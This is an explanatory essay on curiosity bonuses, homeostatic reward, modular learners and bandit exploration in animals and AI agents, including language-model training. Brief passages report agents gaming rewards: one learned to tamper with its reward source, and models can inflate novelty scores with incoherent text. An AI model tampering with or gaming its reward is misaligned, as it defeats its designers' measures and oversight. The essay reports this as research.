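Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in 135 types of simulated environment, each with 100 places. On average, agents seeking information gain were best at discovering every place and at learning how the environment worked. Agents seeking novelty were best at spreading their visits evenly across the places.

The researchers also hid a reward that the agents could find. Seeking information gain worked best if the reward was there from the start, or if it appeared later and the agents learned where it was. If it appeared later without announcement, seeking novelty worked best, because the agents that did so kept checking everywhere.

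The layout of the environment also affected how well each agent explored. Some environments had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave. Novelty-seekers discovered new places faster there, because agents seeking information gain tested every action and kept ending up back in the room, much as a video game sends players back to the start when they die. In mazes with many branches, novelty-seekers missed side passages because they sometimes took a known route to a rarely visited place instead of trying an action for the first time.

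An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result in every type of environment. But all these agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently. Gruaz and colleagues acknowledge that memory limits could change which reward is best, and Sorg and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards are useful because of such limits.

### People keep exploring noise

Human curiosity seems closer to novelty-seeking than to information gain. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues analysed the choices of 57 people who clicked through a network of 61 pictures. Three pictures were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each person had to reach a goal five times. Fifty of the other pictures formed a random region, where two of the three possible clicks led to another random picture in the region and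 the third led out.

The experimenters secretly made it almost impossible to reach more than one of the goals. People whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one. They searched for about as long in the last round as in the second, and spent much of that time in the random region, although they could have worked out that it led nowhere. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring there, even though no better prize existed.

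Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole route towards the goal correctly from memory, so they were not simply lost. A model in which people seek both money and novelty fitted their choices best, followed by one based on information gain. By the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 per cent of individual clicks, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that the model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, may summarise people's behaviour without describing how they decide.

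The random region contained most of the pictures, so anyone who wanted to visit every picture equally often would spend most of their time there. Visiting them equally often is a good way to search when any place might hold a prize. People with the 4-franc goal explored less than the others, as expected if they were exploring to earn more, but some of them also seem to have valued new pictures for their own sake.

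### Rewarding novelty alone

Ignoring the goal completely can sometimes be the best way to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes. One method kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished farthest, on average, from the nearest end points of other robots.

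In the harder maze, the direct way towards the exit led into dead ends. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search produced a robot that solved this maze, while selecting for closeness to the exit did so in only 3 of 40. The maze's outer wall helped novelty search, because the robots eventually ran out of new places to finish. When the researchers opened the wall so that robots could wander away, both methods usually failed.

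Each robot just followed its controller, and the selection process favoured those that behaved differently, so the robots themselves did not need novelty as a goal. Later methods combined novelty with a goal. Go-Explore, for example, first explores to find sequences of actions that earn a high reward, then trains an agent to imitate them.

### Habit and comparison

Curiosity is not the only built-in reward that changes with experience. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan asked in 2022 why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they might have had. They gave simulated agents a reward that can be written roughly as

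w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected reward) + w₃ × (r − aspiration),

where r is the reward for the task and the weights w set how much each part matters. For example, an agent that expects food worth 5 and aspires to food worth 8 gets nothing from the second part and a penalty from the third when it finds food worth 5. It therefore has a reason to look for something better.

In a wide range of environments, these agents learned faster and did better at their tasks than agents given only the task reward, although they were "less happy" by the study's measure. Comparisons encouraged them to explore, and expectations helped most when rewards were rare or their locations changed. The same reward hurt performance when aspirations rose too high or there were many similar options. As with the bird and its worms, the agents did better by the designer's measure because they did not pursue it directly.

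### Curiosity in training language models

Since 2025, researchers have used similar bonuses to train language models to reason. In a common method, the model writes many solutions to a math problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful kinds of solution more likely. Models trained this way often settle on a few approaches too early.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often a model had used each kind of solution. This worked poorly, because their method for grouping solutions put most of them into the same few groups. They then rewarded the model for solutions that it found surprising itself. Their bonus is

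−(1/T) × Σ log π(word t | the problem and the earlier words),

where T is the number of words, or parts of words, and π is the probability that the model gave to each. A solution whose words each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11, and one whose words each had a probability of 0.5 gets 0.69. The researchers capped the bonus so that a strange wrong answer could never earn more than a correct one.

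Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.2 on four sets of mathematics problems when trained without the curiosity bonus, and the same when trained with a constant bonus. Its average rose to 50.6 when the bonus was strong at first and was then removed. The difference is modest and comes from one small model, but it suggests that curiosity helps most early in training and can hinder learning later.

Rewarding unusual text is risky because a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus given only to correct solutions, based on how surprising they are to a frozen earlier version of the model. The designers wanted a stable measure of novelty because, if the current model judged it, the standard would change as the model learned and the bonus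 would do less to keep its solutions varied. *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses the usual purpose of curiosity by using prediction error to steer a model away from unfamiliar answers.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, separate the model rewarded for curiosity from the one people will use. They train an "explorer" with a novelty bonus for correct solutions, then collect the shorter, cleaner correct solutions it produces. They train a "student" from the same starting point as the explorer, first to imitate these solutions and then on correctness alone. They can repeat the process, with each student becoming the starting point for the next round.

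The students did better on mathematics than models trained in the usual way for four times as many steps. When Punjwani and Goldblum instead gave the novelty bonus directly to a single model, its solutions became more varied but it got worse at tests of general knowledge. They explain that a reward for mathematics cannot reveal or repair damage to a model's other knowledge.

### Does the agent's goal change?

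Some added rewards, called shaping rewards, only speed up learning and don't change which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues point out that the reward for variety is different, because it permanently changes what the bird does. The bird chooses each action to maximise its reward, so variety is one of its terminal goals, although for the designer it is only a means of getting worms eaten.

The bird is still consistent, because it always trades variety against worms at the same rate, which the designer fixed in advance.

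The bird's plans are less consistent than its rule. When it plans, it assumes the current bonus for each action will last, although taking the action reduces that bonus. It may plan to return to the same place repeatedly, then lose interest after one visit. The agents in the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues plan this way too. An agent that foresaw the changes in its bonuses could pursue the same total reward without abandoning its plans. The apparent change of mind comes from short-sighted planning and does not require a new goal.

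Bonuses that fade or that designers switch off are closer to training aids, since in the end only the reward for the task remains. But a language model trained with a novelty bonus might still prefer unusual solutions afterward, or it might just know more ways to solve a problem. Test scores aren't enough to tell which. The student in Punjwani and Goldblum's method never received the bonus, but even it could pick up some of the explorer's habits through imitation.

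These experiments support the weak claim about shifting motivation more than the strong claim that capable agents need it. The bird with a good memory does best when it is rewarded only for eating, and the student does well without a novelty reward of its own. The student's training still benefited from a curious explorer, so curiosity can help produce a capable agent without being one of that agent's goals.

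## Several competing drives in one agent

An animal needs food, water, warmth and sleep, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. In 1956 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that an animal can meet these needs without putting them on a single scale of value. He imagined an organism that wanders over a mostly bare surface, can see a short way ahead, and stores enough of each necessity to last a while. When a store runs low, the organism explores until it sees what it lacks and then goes to get it.

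If the organism has a 10 per cent chance of sighting food on each move and can make 100 moves between meals, the chance that it sees no food in time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. To manage thirst as well, it needs only a store of water and a rule for which need comes first, such as seeking whichever of food or water will run out sooner. Simon concluded that such an organism needs no utility function and no way of calculating how much food a drink is worth.

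Simon's argument depends on a generous environment. If each move gave only a 1 per cent chance of sighting food, the organism would run out of energy 37 per cent of the time, and how much thirst it risked to get a meal would matter a great deal. The organism also need not have inconsistent goals. It has no internal scale of value, but an observer might still be able to explain everything it does as if its only goal were to stay alive.

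### Reward for staying in balance

Reinforcement learning normally requires a single number as the reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives this number from the needs of the body. Each internal variable, such as temperature or water level, has a set point, its best value for the animal. The animal receives homeostatic reward for moving these variables towards their set points.

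The theory first combines all the deviations into one quantity, called the drive:

D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum covers all the variables, and n and m are constants that the modeller chooses. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

For example, let n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Eating one unit of food lowers the drive from √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = 9.06 to √(2⁴ + 1⁴) = 4.12, a reward of 4.93. Drinking one unit of water instead brings a reward of only 0.06. If the animal is 3 units short of both, eating brings a reward of 2.88, so greater thirst makes food less rewarding. If it is short of nothing, eating takes it past the set point and the reward is −1.

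Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and D₀ is its drive at the start. Each later level of drive counts once as the result of one step and once as the starting point of the next, so most of the terms cancel. The total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × S,

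where S is the discounted sum of the drive at every later step. Since D₀ is fixed, the agent gets the most reward by making S as small as possible. The proof needs γ to be below 1, because without discounting, every route to the set points would earn the same total.

An agent of this kind can act against a need in the short term. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that heard a bell before each spell of cold. It learned to shiver at the bell, while its temperature was still normal, because being slightly too warm for a moment kept it from getting much too cold later.

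A homeostatic agent's preferences change with its state, but a single measure explains them all. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a single reward can represent many drives, but argues that this is difficult when some drives act as limits. Suppose a bird gets 1 unit of food a day in a safe field and 3 in a dangerous one, with a 2 per cent chance of meeting a hawk. If it wants as much food as possible while keeping the average risk at 1 per cent, it should toss a coin each morning to choose a field. No fixed exchange rate between food and risk makes the coin toss better than both fields. The bird's goal is therefore hard to write as a reward, but it doesn't shift, because the bird can still rank its long-run results consistently.

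Homeostatic reward has an upper limit, since an agent whose needs are met has nothing more to gain. This limit does not always prevent cheating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a standard learning agent with a provable cap on its total homeostatic reward still learned to tamper with the source of that reward, although tampering did not help with its task.

### One learner for each need

A designer can give each need its own learner and combine the learners' recommendations, instead of combining the needs in the reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs in a simulated world with four resources, each concentrated at a different corner of a square ten steps across. The agent had one internal variable for each resource. Each variable started at 0.5, had a set point of 5,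 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent could see the nine squares around it and move in four directions. Resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed at one corner would slowly run short of the other three.

The single learner was a neural network that estimated how much future reward would follow each move, an estimate called a Q-value. The learner's reward was the fall in the combined drive, with n = 4 and m = 2 as in the example above.

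The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same information as the single learner but got reward only for bringing its own variable closer to the set point. The agent added up the four Q-values for each move and took the move with the highest total. In a simplified example with two networks, the food network's Q-values are 5 for north, 4 for east and 0 for south, and the water network's are 0, 4 and 5. The totals are 5, 8 and 5, so the agent goes east, even though neither network gives east its highest value.

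Both agents ran for 30,000 steps without a restart. Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent on the total distance of its four variables from their set points, averaged over the last 15,000 steps.

| Test | Single learner | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Period of extra random moves at the start, from 1 to 10,000 steps | Did better with a longer period | Did equally well with any period, and at 1 step matched or beat the best single learners |
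| Speed of reaching balance | Overshot the set points and took longer to settle | Settled first |
| One variable stuck at 20 from step 15,000 | Lost control of the other three, with no clear recovery | Kept the other three in balance |

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller study by the same team, tested the designs in a wider variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better than single learners when the environment changed. They also kept their variables in better balance as the number of needs grew.

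### Why dividing the agent helped

Dulberg and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The first is that conflict between the learners makes the agent explore. When the water learner's preferences outweigh the others and the agent walks to the water, the food learner gets data from places it would not have led the agent to. All four learners learn from every step, so pursuing one need is a form of exploration for the others. The curious agents in earlier experiments needed a bonus to get a similar benefit.

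The other reason is that each learner has a simpler problem to solve. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computation standard reinforcement learning requires grows exponentially with the number of variables relevant to a decision. Four needs with ten possible levels each have 10,000 combinations, and eight such needs have 100 million. A learner responsible for one need has to distinguish only ten levels of that need, once it has learned that it can ignore the others.

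### Was the single learner as well designed?

In some ways the comparison favoured the single learner. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers tried a range of discount factors, picked the one that suited the single learner best, and used it for both agents.

Both agents used that discount factor, which was 0.5, so they valued a reward ten steps away, the distance between corners, at about a thousandth of an immediate one. The single learner also explored only by making random moves. A curiosity bonus or a better planner might have narrowed the gap, just as better memory and planning removed the need for curiosity in the worm-hunting bird. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single learner that explored an unfamiliar environment and learned where to find what it needed, though it was not tested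 against a modular agent.

The test with the stuck variable has a more specific problem, which is that it almost eliminated the single learner's reward for looking after its other needs, while the modular agent's other three learners got the same rewards as before. A variable stuck at 20 is 15 units from its set point, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root in the single learner's drive. When all the other variables are at their set points, correcting a deviation of 1 unit normally earns a reward of 1. With the stuck variable, the same correction earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002.

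Part of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from the reward formula rather than the division into learners. The sum of the four separate rewards has no such effect, but the 2022 experiments did not test a single learner trained on it. Neither agent had encountered a stuck variable before, and this could also have disrupted the single learner, even with a better reward.

### Does the divided agent have one goal?

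Each learner in the modular agent pursues something different, but the agent always weights their estimates equally. Their rewards add up to one total, the fall in the sum of the squared deviations. The agent's advantage could therefore come entirely from how it learns rather than from what it is trying to achieve. Dulberg and colleagues judge both designs by one overall score.

However, adding Q-values doesn't always maximize the total reward. In ordinary Q-learning, each learner predicts its reward as if it would make all the later choices itself. In 2003 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed that adding Q-values leads to the best policy if each learner instead predicts its reward from the choices the whole agent will actually make.

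Suppose an agent stands between a meal and a drink, each worth 1, and taking either makes the other disappear. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning gives these values:

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the meal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the drink | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each learner values waiting as if it will choose the next action, so the agent waits forever. A single learner would account for getting only one of the two, so it would value waiting at 0.9 and take one immediately. This problem was less likely for the agents in the 2022 study because eating at one corner never removed the resources at another.

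The modular agent that waits forever behaves badly by the standard of any of its learners. The learners have no means of bargaining for a better arrangement, although some theorists expect parts with different goals to do so. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* suggests that the advantages of modular design may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The simulations show that separate drives can help a limited learner, but they don't show that the human brain combines its drives in this way or that its conflicts are useful.

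### The cost of changing course

Competing drives can also waste time. Suppose food and water are 10 minutes apart and an animal is slightly hungrier than thirsty. If it always follows its stronger drive, it eats until hunger falls just below thirst, walks to the water, drinks until thirst falls just below hunger, and walks back. Scientists who study animal behaviour call this dithering.

| Minutes at each place | Share of time spent travelling | Minutes between leaving the water and returning to it |
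|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 21 |
| 5 | 67% | 25 |
| 20 | 33% | 40 |
| 60 | 14% | 80 |

When an animal has to meet two needs in different places, longer visits to each place save travel but leave the other need unmet for longer. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues note in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (2015) that following the stronger drive is provably the best strategy if switching takes no time. If switching does take time, the animal should continue what it is doing for a while after the other need has become greater.

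Ethologists have proposed several mechanisms for this. In Ludlow's 1976 model, the current activity suppresses all others until one becomes strong enough to overcome the suppression. In Houston and Sumida's 1985 model, performing an activity strengthens the motivation for it, much as the first few peanuts can make a person want more. Both models reproduce what animals do after an interruption, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which is right.

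Marshall and colleagues added cross-inhibition to the model by Houston and Sumida, so that hunger suppresses the motivation to drink and thirst suppresses the motivation to eat. Suppose the two needs are equal, each motivation decays at rate k, and each suppresses the other at rate w. Leaving aside the feedback from eating and drinking, the lead L of the stronger motivation over the weaker changes at the rate

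dL/dt = (w − k) × L.

If w is 3 and k is 2, the lead grows 2.7-fold in each unit of time, and the animal commits to one activity. If w is 1 and k is still 2, the lead shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in each unit of time. The motivations then stay close together, so a small change in either need is enough to make the animal switch.

A simulated animal moved between food and water until something interrupted it at a random time. Its score was the sum of its squared remaining needs. The travel time and the risk of interruption were each varied tenfold. The best settings always included cross-inhibition, with suppression stronger than decay. Settings of this kind came within 3 per cent of the best score, while the worst settings were on average more than 12 per cent from it. The model does not account for hunger and thirst growing during the journey. It fits experiments in which animals stayed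 longer at each food and switched less when the foods were farther apart.

In this model, an animal that persists with one activity does better on a single fixed measure than one that always follows its greater need. Persistence makes the animal look less responsive to its needs, because it goes on eating after thirst has become the greater problem. Dulberg's agents had little need for persistence, because crossing from one corner to the next lowered each variable by only 0.04.

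### Hungry and thirsty mice

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, studied how mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose between food and water. Each mouse had two spouts in front of it, one with liquid food and one with water. A smell signalled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. The researchers named the test after Buridan's ass, an old philosophical puzzle in which a donkey stands between food and water and cannot choose.

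The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate regularly as the greater need changed, or choose at random each time. The run lengths fit a constant chance of about 6 per cent of switching after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. A mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and when hunger and thirst were roughly equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

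Both spouts were within reach, so the mice saved no travel by persisting. They may have carried over a habit that is useful where food and water are far apart, although the experiment did not test this. The habit also did them little harm, because a mouse that kept eating while thirsty could drink later in the same session.

About 20 per cent of the recorded neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice before the smell arrived. Richman and colleagues interpret this widespread activity as an internal goal state, which persists for a while and then flips because of random fluctuations in the brain. The mouse's needs make one state or the other more stable, but they don't determine when the switch happens.

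These sudden switches, like a chess player's different moves in the same position, are weak evidence of inconsistent goals, since it hardly matters which of two equal needs the mouse meets first. A better test would measure how much extra food it takes to make a mouse give up a drink at given levels of hunger and thirst, and check whether that amount stays the same across runs.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers used light to activate neurons that signal thirst. Mice that had already eaten and drunk enough sometimes started drinking again and continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Their bodies did not need the water, so they were responding to the thirst signal itself. Thirst and hunger may therefore be separate terminal goals for a mouse, shaped by evolution because animals that pursued both tended to survive.

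## Could one fixed goal produce the same flexible behaviour?

A mouse may want food and water separately, but that shows only what evolution happened to build. The strong claim, that capable agents need shifting motivation, also has to rule out an agent that switches just as well in the service of one goal. The argument for it has four premises:

1. In uncertain, changing environments, agents that shift between pursuits do better.
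2. A bounded agent, which has too little time, memory or computation to work out the best action, cannot work out the right shifts from one fixed goal.
3. Selection or training therefore gives such agents motives that shift, and not only flexible means to a fixed end.
4. More capable agents are still small compared with their world, so they remain bounded.

### When switching pays

Suppose an agent has ten turns and two options. The known option pays 0.6 a turn. The unknown option pays either 0.9 every turn or 0.1 every turn, with equal odds, and one try reveals which. An agent that sticks with the known option gets 6.0. An agent that tries the unknown one first gets 0.5 on average from that turn. It then takes the better option for nine turns, at 0.9 or 0.6 a turn, which averages 0.75. Its expected total is

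0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25.

Exploring is worthwhile even with two turns left, when its expected total is 1.25 against 1.2 for staying with the reliable option, but not with one. Half the time, exploring yields 0.1 and the agent goes straight back to the reliable option. The agent's goal is the highest total throughout, though its switching may look fickle.

Switching helps here because the unknown option's payoff stays the same from turn to turn. If it changed at random every turn, the agent could learn nothing about the next turn by trying it, and should always take the 0.6.

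In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found the same pattern in trained agents. They adapted a small language model to choose among three levers, each with its own chance of paying out. The chances stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. On their scale, choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the best lever scores 1. The agents scored 0.70 when the chances lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted three, and 0.04 when they changed every round.

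Uncertainty can also favour steady caution. A small bird in winter needs enough fat to survive the night, but extra weight makes it slower to dodge predators. Such birds carry more fat where temperatures vary more, according to *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018). A bird can insure itself this way by doing the same thing every day. The premise that shifting helps therefore holds only in environments that are uncertain but change slowly enough for experience to stay useful.

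### Why the best switches are hard to compute

In the ten-turn example, the agent can derive the best plan from its goal with one line of arithmetic. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the general method. The planner treats what the agent knows as part of its situation, so learning something useful counts as moving to a better situation. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. The weed is usually the best food nearby, but one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better, and crawling there takes energy and time. The caterpillar should go and look if it gives enough weight to later meals, but stay if it cares mainly about its next few.

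Researchers call an agent Bayes-optimal if it always follows the best plan of this kind, given its initial beliefs. Such an agent has one fixed goal and explores exactly as much as it expects will best serve that goal.

The number of possible situations grows very fast with the number of options. If each option succeeds with some unknown probability, the agent's knowledge of it is two counts, successes and failures. After 100 tries, there are about 177,000 possible sets of counts for two options, 97 million for three and 5 × 10²¹ for ten. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), in which the options are medical treatments, describes direct calculation as impractical for most real cases with more than two treatments.

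In 1974 Gittins and Jones published a shortcut that rates each option separately. An option's rating, now called the Gittins index, is the value of a guaranteed alternative just good enough to make the agent give that option up. The agent always takes the option with the highest index. If all the options look alike at the start, only 5,151 ratings are needed to cover every possible record of up to 100 tries on an option, however many options there are.

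*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent has a prize of 10. It may open either or both of two boxes, at a cost of 1 each, and then keep only the best prize. Box 1 contains 14 half the time, Box 2 contains 18 a fifth of the time, and each is otherwise empty.

If the agent could open only one box, it should choose Box 1, because the expected gain is ½ × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1, compared with ⅕ × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6 for Box 2. But because it can open the other box if the first is empty, it should start with Box 2, which gives an expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with Box 1. The index correctly puts Box 2 first. A box's index is the value g of the prize in hand at which the box stops being worth opening. For Box 1, ½ × (14 − g) = 1 gives an index of 12, and for Box 2, ⅕ × (18 − g) = 1 gives an index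 of 13.

Scully and Terenin call the theorem behind this method "rather fragile". For repeated choices, *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) lists three conditions: the choices must go on forever, each extra delay must shrink a reward by the same proportion, and the agent must pursue one option at a time. Even the ten-turn example breaks the first condition, because it ends after ten turns.

The theorem also fails if switching has a cost, because an option's value then depends on what the agent was doing before. *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) describes a proof by Banks and Sundaram that no index can then guarantee the best choices, even if the cost is always the same. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) explains that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard if options change while the agent is elsewhere, as bushes do when their berries regrow,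 so almost certainly no efficient method works in every case. The same is true of finding a policy guaranteed to come close to the best. Foraging animals usually face both switching costs and changing options.

A bounded agent usually can't calculate the best times to switch, but it may still do well with a rule of thumb that serves its original goal. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest value. It tries uncertain options often at first and rarely later.

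*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested this rule on a problem with 100 turns. One option always paid 0.5. The others paid 0 on average, but the best of them usually paid more than 0.5. Always taking the guaranteed option would earn 50, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3, close to the 127.7 earned by the best method tested. In simple problems like this one, a bounded agent can therefore switch well without a second goal. More complicated environments may not have such a good rule of thumb.

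### When varied choices are best in themselves

Varied behaviour can be the best plan even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose one behaviour yields 3 offspring in wet years and 0.1 in dry years, and another yields the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally common and nobody can predict them. A lineage that uses only one of the behaviours multiplies by 3 in half the years and by 0.1 in the others, so its typical yearly growth is

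√(3 × 0.1) = 0.55.

If half the lineage's members use each behaviour, it multiplies by (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55 every year. After five wet and five dry years, 1,000 founders that all use the same behaviour have about two descendants, while 1,000 split evenly between the two have about 80,000.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. Haaland and colleagues use the term only for strategies that give up some average success to reduce variation. If six years in ten were wet, wet-year specialists would average 1.84 offspring a year, while the even mix would average 1.55. But the specialists' lineage would shrink over time, multiplying by a geometric average of 0.77 a year. Desert annual plants hedge by keeping some seeds dormant even in good conditions, according to *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*.

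Typical yearly growth does not always predict which lineage will win. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites work in which typical growth predicted the wrong winner in small populations when two types differed by about 0.01. The difference in the example above is a hundred times larger.

A lineage can hedge its bets without any of its members having inconsistent goals. Some seeds sprout while others wait, and even animals with different tastes could each keep the same tastes all their lives. A single agent faces a similar problem if its gains and losses compound, as an investor's do. An investor can split her money between an umbrella company and an ice-cream company with the single goal of getting richer.

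Varied choices are also useful against an opponent who can learn from them. For example, a footballer might take penalties against the same goalkeeper every week. Her chance of scoring depends on where she shoots and which way the goalkeeper dives.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| She shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| She shoots right | 90% | 70% |

If a penalty taker always shoots right, the goalkeeper will learn to dive right, and the penalty taker will score 70 per cent of the time. If she shoots left a third of the time, at random, she will score about 77 per cent of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. She can vary where she shoots while always wanting to score. If her goal changed at random, she would also be hard to predict, but she would sometimes try to miss.

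### Motives for learning

Animals have motives, such as hunger and thirst, that spare them from calculating how to leave the most descendants. Selection can also shape how these motives respond to experience. Fawcett and colleagues report that birds, insects and fish prefer a food they discovered while hungry to an equally good one they discovered while better fed, and sometimes to a better one.

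Simulations suggest that this bias can evolve if the environment alternates slowly between rich and poor conditions, the best food differs between them, and animals can't directly tell which they are in. Hunger is a sign of poor conditions, in which choosing well matters most, so it makes sense for food eaten while hungry to leave a stronger impression. This bias affects what the animal values, not only how it gets what it values. But the animal can still rank its foods consistently once it has learned their values.

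In other cases, selection has produced flexible means of pursuing the same goal. Noisy miners, a kind of bird, search for food in different ways depending on what they are looking for. They use rules about how to move when they hunt for insects and other invertebrates, which are hidden and mobile, but rely on their memory of where the flowers are when they look for nectar.

Training gives a clearer test because researchers can choose the reward. In principle, a reward for the task alone can teach an agent both to explore and to use what it finds. But *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. The agent has to explore before it can practise using what it finds, but it can't tell that exploring is useful until it knows how to use the results.

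The ten-turn example shows how an agent can get stuck not exploring. Early in training, an agent that tries the unknown option and then chooses at random for nine turns gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.45 on average, less than the 6.0 it would get by never exploring. Exploring gives a higher total only once the agent takes the better option more than about 65 per cent of the time in the remaining turns. Until then, training on the total reward teaches it not to explore.

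Norman and Clune observed this in the problem with the guaranteed 0.5. They trained agents with a standard method that rewarded only the total, and in four of five runs the agents learned to take the guaranteed option every time. The same method did well when the guaranteed option gave a reward of 0, because exploring no longer meant giving up a good reward.

The method that earned 127.7 trains two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploring policy gets credit only when the exploiting policy does better as a result. After training, Norman and Clune combine the two into an agent that explores for a fixed number of rounds and then exploits. They choose the number of exploring rounds that gives the highest total.

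The exploring policy, like the curious explorer whose solutions trained a student, helps to produce an agent whose overall plan serves one goal. But its separate objective can also cause harm later, because the policy doesn't learn to avoid losses. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might experiment with dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen.

Lidayan and colleagues show how to turn a curiosity bonus into a shaping reward, the kind that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They view curiosity bonuses as corrections for agents that misjudge how valuable information is. In their method, each state of the agent's knowledge has a score, such as the number of different places it has visited. The bonus at each step is

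γ × new score − old score,

where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, most of the terms cancel and leave

γᵀ × final score − first score.

If the score has an upper limit and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the rest doesn't depend on what the agent does. So the bonus can still guide the agent towards new places early on, but it can't permanently make a worse course of action more rewarding than a better one.

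Rentschler and Roberts trained agents that learned to explore without a curiosity bonus. However, the agents learned from records of random choices, so the exploration that training required had already happened by chance. This suggests that training needs varied experience, which can come from a separate motive, such as curiosity, but doesn't have to.

### Will capable agents outgrow these limits?

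The difference between an agent that is still learning and one that has finished learning matters less if the agent has to keep learning all its life, because it might then also have to keep the motives that help it learn.

Khurram Javed, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that this is the normal situation. His "big world hypothesis" is that for many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. According to a summary of his 2023 talk published by Amii, a Canadian AI institute, the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reasons that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations that suit its part of the world, and keep updating them.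 Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the idea, as they have founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, adds that an agent is part of the world it is trying to understand. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, and if other agents get more too, the world also becomes harder to predict.

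*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties for a simulated big world: giving an agent more capacity never brings diminishing returns, and the best agent of any limited size never stops learning. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical setting of this kind, in which the world is a computation and the agent is a small region inside it, so the agent always has less capacity than the world.

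In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But this result depends on the goal they give the agent, called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its behaviour keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from its own past. Their experiments measure how much better an agent predicts than one that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops can't score at all. An agent with a different goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, might learn everything it needs and then stop without doing any worse.

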